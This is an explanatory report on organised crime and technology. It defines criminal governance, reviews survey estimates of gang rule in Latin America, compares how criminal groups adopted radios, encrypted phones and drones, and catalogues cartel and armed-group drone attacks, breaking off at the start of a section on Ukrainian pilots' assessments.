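# Organised Crime and AI: Adoption, Criminal Rule and the Limits of Control

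## What are organised crime, criminal governance and AI capability?

Organised crime is serious crime that lasting groups commit for profit. These groups include drug cartels, prison gangs, mafias and fraud syndicates. Like legitimate businesses, they buy technology such as phones, cameras, drones and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). Some also act somewhat like governments by forbidding theft, settling quarrels and collecting regular payments from people who live or trade in their area. It is hard to discuss how AI affects these activities without defining terms, because writers use "cartel", "terrorist", "control" and especially "AI" to mean quite different things.

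### Who counts as an organised crime group

The closest thing to an agreed definition comes from the United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, in force since 2003. *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, explains that the treaty defines an organized criminal group rather than organized crime itself. The group must have at least three people, exist for a period of time, and act together to commit at least one serious crime for financial or other material benefit. A serious crime is one with a maximum sentence of four years or more. The group can be loosely structured, with changing membership and no formal ranks.

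Three friends who steal cars for a few months could meet that test. The groups that matter most for criminal rule last longer, as do the syndicates behind scam compounds. These compounds are guarded sites where fraud companies house workers who defraud people online. Many of the workers are victims of trafficking.

A lone cybercriminal falls outside the definition. Someone who writes malware and empties bank accounts alone may do as much damage as a gang, but has no members to discipline and no territory to control. The distinction can be unclear, since the same person may buy stolen passwords from one stranger and launder money through another, and a prosecutor might argue that they form a loose group. If software can do work that once needed a crew, AI would also make the required number of members the hardest criterion to apply.

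Insurgents, like organised criminals, have numbers and staying power, and often illegal income, but their purpose is different. In *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance*, the political scientist Benjamin Lessing (2020) distinguishes the two by their stated aims. He writes that rebels want to take over the state, secede from it or reform it, whereas criminal groups rarely seek formal power. He concedes that some cases are borderline, such as "lapsed" insurgents who now live mainly off illegal trade.

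InSight Crime's *National Liberation Army (ELN)* (2026) describes the Colombian group as both the country's last remaining insurgent group and one of Latin America's most powerful criminal organisations. The ELN began as a Marxist-Leninist guerrilla force that funded itself through extortion and kidnapping and kept its distance from the drug trade for decades. Several of its units now control important cocaine enclaves, and its fronts have moved away from political work. Correal, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *EE. UU. ayudó a Venezuela en un ataque letal contra el ELN*, still call it a rebel army, one that for years trafficked cocaine and oversaw illegal gold mines in Venezuela. When the United States and its regional allies declared 24 organisations terrorist in September 2026, they listed the ELN beside ordinary mafias, as El País reported in *Estados Unidos y sus aliados declaran la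 guerra a las 24 bandas* (2026).

Terrorist lists also blur the line between organised crime and political violence. In February 2025 the US State Department designated eight Latin American groups as foreign terrorist organisations. *Designation of International Cartels* (2025) names six Mexican cartels, including those of Sinaloa and Jalisco, along with the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and the Central American gang MS-13. The label normally goes to groups that use violence for political ends rather than for money, according to the Associated Press's *A look at the 8 Latin American crime groups* (2025). *The US labels another Latin American cartel a terrorist group* (Rueda, 2025) reports that Colombia's Clan del Golfo was added in December 2025. That group had long tried to look political. Lessing points out that it called itself the Gaitanista Self-Defence Forces of Colombia while other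 armed groups were negotiating peace deals. Brazil's two largest prison gangs joined the list in June 2026.

A designation changes what a government may do to a group and to those who deal with it, but not the group's aims. A cartel on the terrorist list therefore remains an organised crime group, and the ELN remains a hybrid whichever list it appears on.

### What criminal governance means

Lessing defines criminal governance as "the imposition of rules or restriction on behavior by a criminal organization", and he counts any group engaged in crime as a criminal organisation, even a corner gang. Moving drugs through a neighbourhood does not by itself meet this definition. The rules may apply to the organisation's own members, to other criminals, such as independent drug dealers or the inmates of a prison wing that the gang controls, or to residents with no part in crime. Lessing calls this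 last case "gang rule", and most studies of criminal governance are about it.

Rules made for one of these populations tend to spread to the others. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a prison gang from São Paulo, first held what it calls *debates*, a kind of jury hearing, to settle conflicts among its own members, then extended them to other inmates. Later, when the gang banned unauthorised violence in the city's outskirts, juries of imprisoned leaders used the same procedure to decide which killings to allow. Residents then began to bring their own disputes to the gang, so many that a police detective complained that neighbourhood and domestic quarrels were clogging up the wiretaps.

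Groups differ widely in what they regulate. Many ban theft and contact with the police, and many punish rape. Some impose curfews or rules about noise and motorcycles. In one informal settlement in Fortaleza, Brazil, a hand-painted sign threatened gossipers with ten beatings per group. Gangs may also lend money, hand out food and medicine, decide who can sell which drugs where, or deliver votes to a candidate. In Rio de Janeiro, militias with links to the police often run forced monopolies on cooking gas and cable television. Other groups do hardly any of this. In Colombia, Medellín's gangs govern civilians intensively, while Cali's take little interest in doing so.

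Lessing does not count "pure extortion", where the only rule is to pay, as criminal governance. Consider a hypothetical case in which a baker in a city like Medellín works round the corner from a police station. Every week a young man from the local gang collects an extortion fee, a regular payment made under threat, which people in Medellín call a *vacuna* (vaccine). The gang also forbids robbery on the street. When a customer won't settle a debt, or a neighbour plays music until four in the morning, the baker complains to the gang's local boss, who rules on the dispute that evening and may make the loser sweep the pavement. A teenager on the corner works as a lookout (in Mexico, a *halcón*), watching for police and strangers. If the gang only collected the weekly fee, without banning robbery or settling disputes, Lessing's definition would not count this as criminal governance.

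The state is still present in areas that gangs run. The baker votes, pays the electricity bill, sends a daughter to the state school and sees patrol cars go by. If the gang turns abusive, someone can ring the police tip line, as residents of Rio's gang-run neighbourhoods regularly do. Rebels typically govern "liberated zones" that the army cannot easily enter, whereas criminal groups rarely have exclusive control of anything. State forces can usually enter their areas at will, though sometimes they have to fight their way in. Lessing borrows the phrase "duopoly of violence" to describe this arrangement.

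In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Lessing argues that corruption is logically separate from criminal governance, because officials benefit from the order a gang provides whether or not anyone pays them. A prison warden's job, for example, is easier when a gang keeps the peace. Gangs may also welcome teachers and nurses while trying to keep detectives out. After one gang took over a violent neighbourhood in João Pessoa, Brazil, it banned crimes against state social workers so that they would resume their visits.

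### How many people live with it

For a long time, researchers had hundreds of studies of criminal governance in particular places but did not know how widespread it was overall. In 2020, the polling organisation Latinobarómetro asked 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 Latin American countries about it. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) used the answers to make the first estimate of its extent from nationally representative surveys.

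Interviewers first asked whether there were organised crime, armed groups, drug groups or gangs in the respondent's municipality or neighbourhood. They then read anyone who said yes a list of roles these groups might play: controlling robberies and improving security, imposing order in the area, extorting people or businesses, using violence, or something else. Respondents could choose several. Uribe and colleagues counted people as living with criminal governance if their answers included security or order.

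Across the region, 14% of respondents gave such an answer. National figures ranged from 5% to 26%, with Brazil the highest. Scaled up to whole populations, this is 77 to 101 million people, allowing for sampling error. (Lessing's earlier essay gave 13% and 79 million, from a provisional version of the same work.) Far more Latin Americans, 52% to 58%, live near a criminal group, so the presence of a gang does not by itself imply gang rule.

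The population estimate assumes that each national sample resembles its country. To check this, the researchers modelled how answers varied with age, gender, schooling and employment, then weighted each type of person by their share in the census. This gave a lower range of 67 to 90 million. The reweighting corrects for who answered the survey, but not for how they understood the question or what they were afraid to say.

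The question excludes groups that only extort, which follows from Lessing's definition but leaves out many people who pay criminals every week. Even the answers about extortion are uncertain, because residents may not use that word for a regular payment. In El Salvador, people who pay MS-13 often call it "rent". The survey also did not measure intensity, so a resident whose local gang prohibits robbery around a single drug corner counts the same as one who lives under heavily armed rule in a shantytown. The wording includes people who live *with* criminal governance, whether or not they personally have to obey it, and "municipality or neighborhood" left some doubt about how large an area respondents had in mind.

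Most of the known errors make the estimate too low. In Central America and the Dominican Republic, no respondent chose more than one role, which suggests that people there thought they could pick only one. Anyone who experienced both order and extortion but chose extortion was not counted. The true rates in El Salvador, Guatemala and Nicaragua could be as much as twice the reported ones, but because these countries are small, the regional total would rise by 4 million at most. In Colombia, a 2023 telephone survey that asked about the respondent's neighbourhood found a rate of 15%, compared with 9% in Latinobarómetro. One possible error would make the estimate too high, because "armed groups" could include guerrillas such as the ELN.

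The police station in the baker's example fits a wider pattern. Among respondents who reported a criminal group, those in districts with more police stations and military bases per head were more likely to say that the group governed. This is evidence against the common assumption that gangs rule only where the state is absent, though the correlation doesn't establish causation or explain why groups choose to govern. The survey dates from 2020, and no earlier wave included questions about governance. It can serve as a baseline from before the recent spread of AI tools, but it can't show whether technology has made criminal rule more or less common.

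### Remote control, automation and trained models

People often describe criminals as using "AI" when the machines involved contain none. An FPV ("first-person view") drone, for example, is a small aircraft that a pilot steers remotely using live video from its onboard camera. Pilots often fly it straight into a target as a one-way weapon. If the video link fails, the pilot can't see where the drone is going. None of this requires AI, so drone attacks should not automatically be counted as AI attacks.

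Ordinary automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote beforehand. A drone that flies through a list of coordinates is automatic, and so is a script that sends the same text message to 50,000 phone numbers. Both can run with nobody watching, but a drone sent to the coordinates of a parked truck will fly there even if the truck has left.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal values until its outputs fit a large set of examples, such as pictures, recordings or pages of text. The model can then handle inputs that were not among those examples. An AI capability is a task that such a model performs, such as recognising a face, cloning a voice or keeping a drone locked on to a moving truck after the pilot's signal is lost. The best-known type of model is the large language model (LLM), which learns from text and can write, translate and converse. With added software,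 it can also carry out tasks such as searching the web or running programs.

Who can interfere with criminal use depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts an LLM on its own computers can add a safety filter, which is software that checks inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful content. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker can't see how it is used, and a user can leave the filter off. Governments can use export controls, which require a seller to get permission before sending specified goods, software or knowledge abroad. These are most effective at a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain with so few suppliers that their refusal to sell would deny buyers the capability altogether.

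Real operations can combine manual control, scripts and trained models. A pilot might fly a drone by hand for three kilometres and let a trained model hold the target for the last 300 metres. In a scam compound, a script could send the opening messages, an LLM could draft the replies, and a human worker could ask for the money. Calling either operation "AI-powered" explains little unless it is also clear which task the model did and whether the crime would have failed without it.

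### Four grades of evidence

Criminals hide what they use, police forces have budgets to defend, and security companies have products to sell. Claims about criminal AI therefore need sorting by what stands behind them:

1. **Seizures, court records and audits.** Someone has examined the device, the files or the accounts, and others can challenge the findings.
2. **Systematic datasets and interviews.** Researchers gathered many cases or testimonies by a stated method. The 18-country survey belongs here.
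3. **Single official or press claims.** One agency, company or news report asserts something that outsiders cannot readily check. An example is the account by Correal and colleagues of a strike on the ELN in late October 2026, in which four US officials told them that American intelligence and drones had helped Venezuelan forces.
4. **Forecasts.** Someone expects a thing to happen, or argues that it could.

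The grades are ordered by how firmly a claim is supported, regardless of how widely it applies. A court exhibit can prove that one cartel owned a signal jammer without showing whether any other cartel has one. A survey can cover a continent, but its results still depend on what frightened respondents will tell an interviewer. Each grade also applies only to the exact claim. If police seize a drone, the claim that it exists is grade 1, but the claim that it "used AI" stays at grade 3 until someone has examined its onboard software.

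## Do criminal groups adopt new technology early?

Calling criminals "early adopters" can mean that they invent technology, that they buy it soon after it reaches ordinary consumers, or that they are quick to use it on a large scale. A gang that buys a new drone model in its first month on sale has adopted it early, even if it invented nothing and uses the drone badly. A cartel that gives walkie-talkies to a thousand lookouts is using an old technology, but may be the first criminal group in its country to use it on that scale.

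Criminals appear to invent little technology themselves. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) write in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that new kinds of software vulnerability rarely if ever come from the online criminal underground, which lacks the money, skills and equipment for research. Academics, security companies and government agencies find most of them. Criminals are more inventive in adapting other people's mature products and working out how to make money from them. It is still unclear how soon and how widely they do this.

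### A four-stage curve, drawn mainly from terrorists

Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, proposed an "adoption curve" for violent non-state actors, which include terrorists, insurgents and cartels. The curve describes what tends to happen when such a group tries to use a newly widespread consumer technology for its own purposes.

During *early adoption*, the group usually fails or gets poor results. In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter meant to spray the nerve agent sarin. The cult had physicists and chemists among its members and perhaps $1.5 billion at its peak, but the helicopter crashed on the second attempt. In 2002, supporters of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba bought radio-control equipment with an advertised range of five miles, but it lost reception after 200 metres.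 They emailed the seller about returning it.

During *iteration*, most improvements come from the manufacturer, which develops the product for ordinary customers. The group benefits from each new version while it keeps experimenting. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues date this stage to 2005–2014 for drones, when short range, difficult handling, small payloads and high prices still held most groups back. Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate, planned to fly model aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. He believed he could get planes that carried 20 kilograms, but the ones he had obtained by his arrest in 2011 could carry about 2.5.

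*Breakthrough* comes when the group's success rate rises sharply. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a four-rotor drone that a beginner could fly out of the box. It cost less than $2,000, whereas the Canadian drones that Libyan rebels received in 2011 were worth $100,000 to $150,000 each. Islamic State was filming propaganda from the air by 2014. In October 2016 a bomb disguised as a battery inside one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters who had shot the drone down. During the fighting for Mosul, the head of US special operations counted 70 drones in the air within 24 hours.

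The final stage is *competition*, in which manufacturers, internet platforms and governments develop countermeasures and the group tries to get round them. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues make no general prediction about who wins.

They also stress that groups don't always follow the curve. Some never get past their early failures, and others succeed spectacularly at first and then struggle. With so many exceptions allowed, it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the curve. The two detailed case studies, on drones and on Islamic State's use of social media, both cover groups that eventually succeeded with the technology, so they can't show how often groups try a technology and give it up.

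The curve may work differently for groups that want money. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues caution that jihadists are more ideological than cartels, and that analysts should allow for a group's aims. A terrorist group can accept nine failed attacks if the tenth makes headlines worldwide. A trafficker who already has trucks with hidden compartments will want a new method to be cheaper and less risky. But the profit motive can also make a crude tool worthwhile sooner. A payload of 2.5 kilograms was far too small for Ferdaus's plan, but that much cocaine is valuable. Smugglers were already using drones in 2011, before the Phantom existed.

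### Which armed groups take up drones

A curve based on a handful of famous groups also does not explain why some groups acquire drones while others, with access to the same shops, do not. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed (2024) assembled data on 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 and tested statistically which group characteristics predicted drone adoption.

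Chávez and Swed found that links with other armed groups were the strongest predictor of whether an armed group adopted drones. Sponsorship by Iran also made adoption more likely, which partly supports the impression from earlier writing that drones were mostly used by jihadists with territory in the Middle East and Iranian backing. Groups that carried out more intensive attacks were also more likely to pursue drones, as were drug-trafficking groups. The finding on drug-trafficking groups is the best available evidence that seeking profit does not in itself make an armed group slow to adopt.

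Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, in their discussion of how organisations learn, suggest a possible reason why links between groups matter so much even though anyone can order a drone online. Manuals and websites are good for sharing written knowledge, but poor for teaching the practical skill that comes from doing a job. An ally with experience of flying drones can teach that skill in person. The statistics can't confirm this explanation, because groups that are good at making allies may also be good at acquiring equipment.

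The data are also weak because the records of drone use come from open sources, as Swed and Chavez explain in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*. A group whose drones were never publicly reported could therefore look like a non-user, and well-connected groups may simply attract more attention. By the standards set out earlier, this is grade 2 evidence. It also concerns armed groups, so the result doesn't extend to fraud syndicates that work from an office.

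Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, put the turning point in drone use at around 2013. Before then, drones were largely limited to groups with higher capacity. Afterwards, a broad range of groups used them, including cartels and criminal syndicates. Some groups still had good reason not to. Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, found that use depended heavily on the setting of the conflict and the group's aims, as well as on its capacity. A gang that already has lookouts throughout its territory, for example, might gain little from a drone.

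### Why illegal markets punish experiment

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats online criminals as entrepreneurs and examines what a new type of crime needs to start, grow and last. Its account has six stages, which can be illustrated with an invented example of a small crew that sends text messages pretending to be from a bank.

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Here, most people must have a mobile phone and a bank account they can use remotely.
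2. **Barriers to entry** keep people out. The crew needs a list of phone numbers, a convincing fake website and someone who can set it up.
3. **Paths to scale** let the crime grow beyond a first experiment. The crew might rent its system to other fraudsters instead of finding every victim itself.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow that growth. Stolen passwords are worth little until someone moves the money through accounts that the bank won't freeze.
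5. **Weak defenders** leave room to operate. The bank, the phone company and the police may each see only part of the fraud.
6. **Saturation** eventually limits it. Once dozens of crews are texting the same people, fewer of them reply.

A legitimate start-up could borrow or sell shares while it solved these problems. Criminals have to pay for new products out of their profits, which the researchers compare on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Hughes and colleagues give other reasons why experiments tend to fail early. No institution protects a promising idea from predatory competitors, and news of what works spreads poorly. Police arrest some of the skilled people, and legitimate technology companies hire others. Most criminals have little to gain from being first and do better with methods that already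 work.

This seems to conflict with the adoption curve. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that violent groups must "innovate or die", because police, armies and rivals destroy those that don't change. Hughes and colleagues expect the same kind of pressure to make genuine innovation rare. Both can be right if pressure forces groups to change their methods but also makes them adopt ones that others have already tested, since copying is cheaper and safer than research.

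But the six-stage account is based on cybercrime, and Hughes and colleagues explicitly exclude serious organised crime groups from their study. A cartel with huge cocaine profits has far more to spend than a small operation. Two cases from before the recent spread of AI tools show what groups with that much money did with new technology.

### The Zetas' radio network

Mexico's Gulf cartel began building a private radio system around 2004 in the border city of Matamoros, and by 2008 it was working in most Mexican states, according to Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico*. The man behind it was José Luis del Toro Estrada, who ran a small shop in McAllen, Texas, that sold two-way radios and installed car alarms. The cartel's armed wing, the Zetas, which included deserters from the Mexican army's special forces, kept control of the system when the two groups split in 2010.

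A taxi driver working as a lookout could report an army convoy by radio, and repeaters, which receive and boost signals, would relay the message from antenna to antenna. In remote areas Del Toro put repeaters on towers powered by solar panels or car batteries, some painted green to blend in with the trees. In cities he attached antennas to existing commercial towers and reprogrammed repeaters belonging to companies such as Nextel. Using commercial software, he could manage thousands of handsets remotely, connect bosses in different cities, and disable the radios of captured members so that nobody could listen in.

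None of this required new technology. A security analyst told WFSU (2011) that such networks are relatively simple to build, often from commercial equipment, and that the FARC, then Colombia's largest guerrilla force, had set up its own repeaters in the jungle and mountains. The cartel's network stood out for its size and central control, but the cartel was late to radio and was not the first armed group in the region to build a private network.

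The evidence that the system existed is grade 1. Del Toro pleaded guilty in a US federal court to conspiracy to distribute cocaine, and his plea agreement describes how each local Gulf cartel boss had to buy towers, repeaters and radios for his own territory. According to an Associated Press report in the Arizona Daily Star in December 2011, the Mexican army had seized at least 167 antennas, 155 repeaters and 1,446 radios. The system's extent is less certain. US officials told the AP that the equipment belonged to a single network running from the US border into Guatemala, but a Mexican military official denied that Mexican forces had been targeting one network along the whole Gulf Coast.

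The later part of the adoption curve fits this case better than the beginning. Soldiers tore down towers and the cartel rebuilt them after the soldiers left, as expected in the competition stage. There is no record of an early period of failure. There may have been one that nobody outside the cartel heard about, since a tower that didn't work in 2004 was unlikely to make the news. It is more likely that the cartel had few early failures because manufacturers had already been improving radio for decades.

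The cartel could also afford a project that would have bankrupted a malware gang. Popular Science estimates that the system cost tens of millions of dollars, which one large cocaine shipment could have repaid. The cartel hired an expert to overcome the main barrier to entry, and its local bosses shared the cost of expansion. Skilled labour was the most likely bottleneck. Del Toro had a team of specialists, and the network lasted at least three years after his arrest in 2008. In 2009 gunmen kidnapped nine Nextel technicians from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo, and at least 27 other engineers and specialists later disappeared. Popular Science suggests that the Zetas may have forced such people to maintain the network, but nobody has proved it.

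### Encrypted phones from specialist suppliers

Traffickers in Europe also wanted to talk without the police listening, but many bought a finished service instead of building one. EncroChat sold phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for every six months of service, or around €4,000 in the first year. According to Eurojust (2020), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, the phones had no camera, microphone, GPS or USB port and ran a hidden operating system for encrypted messages. Users could erase everything by entering a special PIN, for instance during an arrest, and a 24-hour helpdesk could wipe the phone remotely.

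Cartels and mafias did not develop this service. Hughes and colleagues write that services of this kind generally repurpose existing technology, and that they come from independent specialists seeking a niche supplying other criminals. The specialist pays for the development and deals with the early faults, so a trafficker can subscribe without needing engineers.

The six-stage account explains the growth of these services well. A guest on the podcast Darknet Diaries pointed out that buyers of a similar phone, Phantom Secure, were also paying for a place in a closed network. If a trafficker's wholesaler used one brand, the trafficker needed it too, so each customer gave others a reason to join. Investigators estimated that EncroChat had more than 60,000 users. If only half of them subscribed at any one time, they would have paid the company about €90 million a year.

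EncroChat's encrypted phones protected criminal groups from the police for a while, then suddenly left them exposed. French gendarmes began investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime, and they learned that it used servers in France. They eventually installed a technical device that got round the encryption, and police read many of the messages as they were being sent. On 13 June 2020 the company discovered the breach and told its users to throw their phones away at once. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports 6,558 arrests and close to €900 million seized or frozen. These are the agencies' own totals, and the agencies had reason to present the operation as a success, but even much lower figures would represent a disaster for the customers.

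EncroChat's phones worked from the day users bought them, and the worst failure came after tens of thousands of people had come to rely on them. The adoption curve instead places the worst failures at the start, while a group is still learning. Buying from a specialist meant that users didn't have to experiment, but it put their messages within reach of anyone who could get into one company's system. Owning a phone sold largely to criminals also helped to identify the owner as one. Police further exploited this dependence on a single supplier with An0m, an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly ran and that copied every message to investigators. Risky Business' *Crimephones are a cop's best friend* discusses whether such phones have been a net gain for the police in the long run.

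### Early buyers of finished products

The record supports calling some criminal groups early adopters, but only in the sense that they buy commercial products fairly soon after these become cheap and reliable. Drones are the clearest example. EncroChat's customers were quick to buy a specialised service, though it was built from existing technology. The Zetas were not early adopters of radio even in this limited sense. Their radios are better evidence that a rich group can expand an old technology very fast once it has a use for it. Berry, in *Risk Actants and the Socio-Technical Evolution of Illicit Drug Markets Through Time*, follows drug markets through pagers, mobile phones and the internet, all of which dealers took from the consumer economy.

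These cases probably make criminals look more adept than they are, because successful projects lead to seizures and trials while abandoned ones leave little evidence. They also suggest that the date of an invention is a poor guide to when criminals will use it. Better guides are when the legitimate product became affordable, whether it works better than a group's existing methods, and whether someone will sell it ready to use.

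In 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues forecast that violent groups would probably bring AI into every part of their operations. Hughes and colleagues found only patchy adoption on cybercrime forums up to mid-2026. They expect new criminal markets to emerge once ordinary businesses have successfully automated their work with AI agents. Both forecasts are grade 4 claims, but the way criminal groups adopted radios, phones and drones better supports the expectation that they will follow commercial users.

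## How do criminal groups use drones, and how much of it involves AI?

Criminal groups use drones to carry contraband, watch people, drop explosives and, more recently, crash into targets. A person with a controller and a video screen can do all of this without AI, and the evidence suggests that criminal groups usually fly their drones this way.

### From smuggling to one-way attacks

Mexican cartels began smuggling by drone in 2010, according to *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation based in Geneva. The study also lists a 2015 flight that carried 13 kilograms of heroin across the US border. A drone replaces the courier on the most dangerous part of the journey. One person launches it, and another waits at an agreed spot on the far side, where it lands or drops its load.

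The same method works over prison walls, where the flight is short and prisoners can't buy elsewhere. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) traces such attempts back to 2014, mainly in Brazil, where drones replaced the pigeons that had carried messages and small packages. The US Department of Justice recorded 130 drone incidents at federal prisons between 2015 and 2019, which Ginn and Goodwin say is probably far too low.

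Drones used for reconnaissance send live video to their pilots, who can warn smugglers about patrols. In 2019 a US border agent in El Paso saw a drone keeping watch during an illegal crossing. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026) places reconnaissance before smuggling, so it is unclear which use came first in Mexico. The Colombian record is easier to follow. The UN Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026) reports that people in Tumaco, near the border with Ecuador, reported drones monitoring illegal coca crops in 2018. In 2019 the armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives in the same municipality.

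To drop a bomb, the pilot hovers the drone above the target and releases the load by remote command. This suits stationary targets, such as houses and police stations. Accuracy is often poor, and UNMAS reports that overloaded drones sometimes release their explosives by accident. Mexican cartels have dropped munitions from drones since at least 2017, according to Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that in April 2021 Mexico's defence secretary acknowledged attacks in Jalisco, Guanajuato and Michoacán, including one that wounded two police officers in Aguililla.

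In a one-way attack, the pilot flies the drone into the target, where it explodes on impact. The group loses the aircraft, which matters less as prices fall, but the drone doesn't need enough battery for a return flight. Investigators also find it harder to trace the network behind a drone that never flies back to its pilot, though serial numbers or flight data in the wreckage may still help them. US researchers who catalogued attacks in Mexico found that the Jalisco cartel (CJNG) had used FPV drones that detonate on contact. The experts Amaya consulted agreed that nobody had reported organised crime using "kamikaze" drones in Latin America, but they may have been thinking of purpose-built military weapons rather than small commercial drones with bombs attached, which are cruder but used in the same way.

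### Mexico's 221 recorded attacks

That catalogue comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security and based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) used publicly available information to record 221 weaponised drone incidents in Mexico over the five years. Of these, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people, so about seven in eight attacks killed nobody as far as the data show. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises the study.

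Doctor and colleagues linked 42 of the incidents to CJNG, the most of any group, and about 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana. This ranking is uncertain because they could not link 136 incidents, more than 60% of the total, to any named group. La Nueva Familia would rank first if it was responsible for 15 of the unattributed incidents and CJNG for none.

A few days of fighting can also dominate a group's record. La Nueva Familia had 20 recorded incidents in 2024, 15 of them between 22 and 24 March, and two in 2025. The number of explosives it dropped in those three days is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's summary of the report gives more than 20, but the journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), an account of an NCITE webinar, gives more than 40.

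Cartels most often used drones against civilians, community defence forces and rival groups. They attacked police and soldiers less often, but those attacks appeared to be increasing. *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Håvard Haugstvedt found a similar pattern in 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024. Islamic State and the Houthis mostly aim their drones at military and security targets, but Mexican cartels hit civilians and private property far more often. Haugstvedt interprets this as a deliberate signal of who holds authority in an area. In parts of rural Michoacán, cartels seem to have wanted to drive everyone off the land, and Brookings attributes the flight of tens of thousands of people to CJNG's bombing.

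NCITE drew on data from ACLED, an organisation that turns news and other reports of political violence into a database of "events". ACLED (2026) explains that its coders combine all air and drone strikes on the same date, in the same place and between the same actors into one event, so four bombs dropped on one village in a day would normally count as one event rather than four.

ACLED can also record drone strikes under other categories. If a group drops a grenade from a drone during a gunfight, ACLED codes the episode as an armed clash and mentions the drone only in a note. It codes attacks that security forces prevent as "disrupted weapons use". Researchers can find some of these cases by searching the notes if the original report mentioned a drone, but attacks that nobody reported are missing from the data. ACLED also acknowledges that much of its Mexican data lacks details about actors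 and motives, which helps to explain the 136 unattributed incidents.

Mexico's defence ministry seems to have counted many more attacks. *The drone war in Mexico*, a forum post by F-14ATomcat, quotes ministry figures of 107 drone bombings in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, a total of 600 in two and a half years. A forum post is a weak source, and Armament Research Services gives 260 as the number for 2023 without limiting it to six months. The ministry may also have counted individual bombs rather than attacks. Still, the gap is so large that NCITE's 221 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total. NCITE's data are grade 2 evidence, and more reliable on where attacks happen and whom they hit than on how many there are.

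### Colombia, Brazil and the US border

By June 2026 Colombia had more armed-drone attacks than any other country in the Americas, according to ACLED figures in The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry recorded 61 "effective" attacks on the security forces in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The Guardian reported ACLED figures of 38 and 149 for the same years. UNMAS cites 119 officially reported incidents for 2024, almost twice the ministry's number of effective attacks. The ministry's figures are not a full count because they leave out attacks on civilians and rival groups.

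The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia's Defences* (2026) reports 318 attacks in 2026 by 1 October, or one every 20 hours. If that figure uses the same definition as the ministry's, the year is on course for about 425 attacks, roughly a quarter more than in 2025, when attacks rose more than fivefold.

Not all of this is organised crime in the strict sense, since the groups responsible include the ELN and factions of the former FARC guerrillas that rejected the 2016 peace agreement. But UNMAS concludes that they use armed drones mainly to control drug trafficking and illegal mining corridors rather than to defeat the army, which is much the same reason a cartel would have.

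The deadliest incident attributed to a criminal drone in Colombia may not have been a drone attack. On 21 August 2025 a police helicopter on a coca-eradication mission came down near Amalfi, in the department of Antioquia. DW (2025) reported 12 deaths that day, and Ginn and Goodwin repeat that number in their list of drone cases. The final toll was 13 police officers, all named in the departmental government's decree of mourning, *Por medio del cual se declara día de duelo* (Gobernación de Antioquia, 2025). UNMAS, which also counts three injured, gives an explosive drone and mines laid at the improvised landing site as possible causes. The helicopter was clearly attacked, but until investigators determine the cause, the case is not firm evidence that a drone can bring one down.

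Brazilian gangs first used drones for prison deliveries, and later to watch police and drop explosives. In October 2025, about 2,500 police and soldiers raided favelas in Rio de Janeiro held by the Comando Vermelho, one of the country's largest criminal groups, and footage showed a bomb falling towards them from the air. Amaya gives no national total for Brazil but cites ACLED's count of around 670 armed-drone events across Latin America between 2018 and August 2026, more than 72% of them since the start of 2025. The events took place in 182 municipalities, 97 of them in Colombia and 85 in the rest of the region, including Mexico and Brazil.

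Few of the drones at the US border carry weapons, so estimates there measure something different. Brookings reports that General Gregory Guillot, then head of US Northern Command, testified to Congress in March 2024 that some 1,000 drones a month crossed from Mexico for smuggling or to watch law enforcement. Austin Doctor of NCITE has cited Homeland Security figures of tens of thousands of flights near the border in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. Both numbers are grade 3 claims. A drone flying near a border has not necessarily crossed it, and a sensor that detects a flight may not show who launched it or why. Despite these flights, the vast majority of synthetic drugs still enter the United States hidden in cargo or private vehicles, according to Brookings.

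### What Ukrainian pilots thought criminals could do

Ginn and Goodwin assessed how useful drones could be to criminals by asking serving Ukrainian drone pilots what each of several hypothetical crimes would require.

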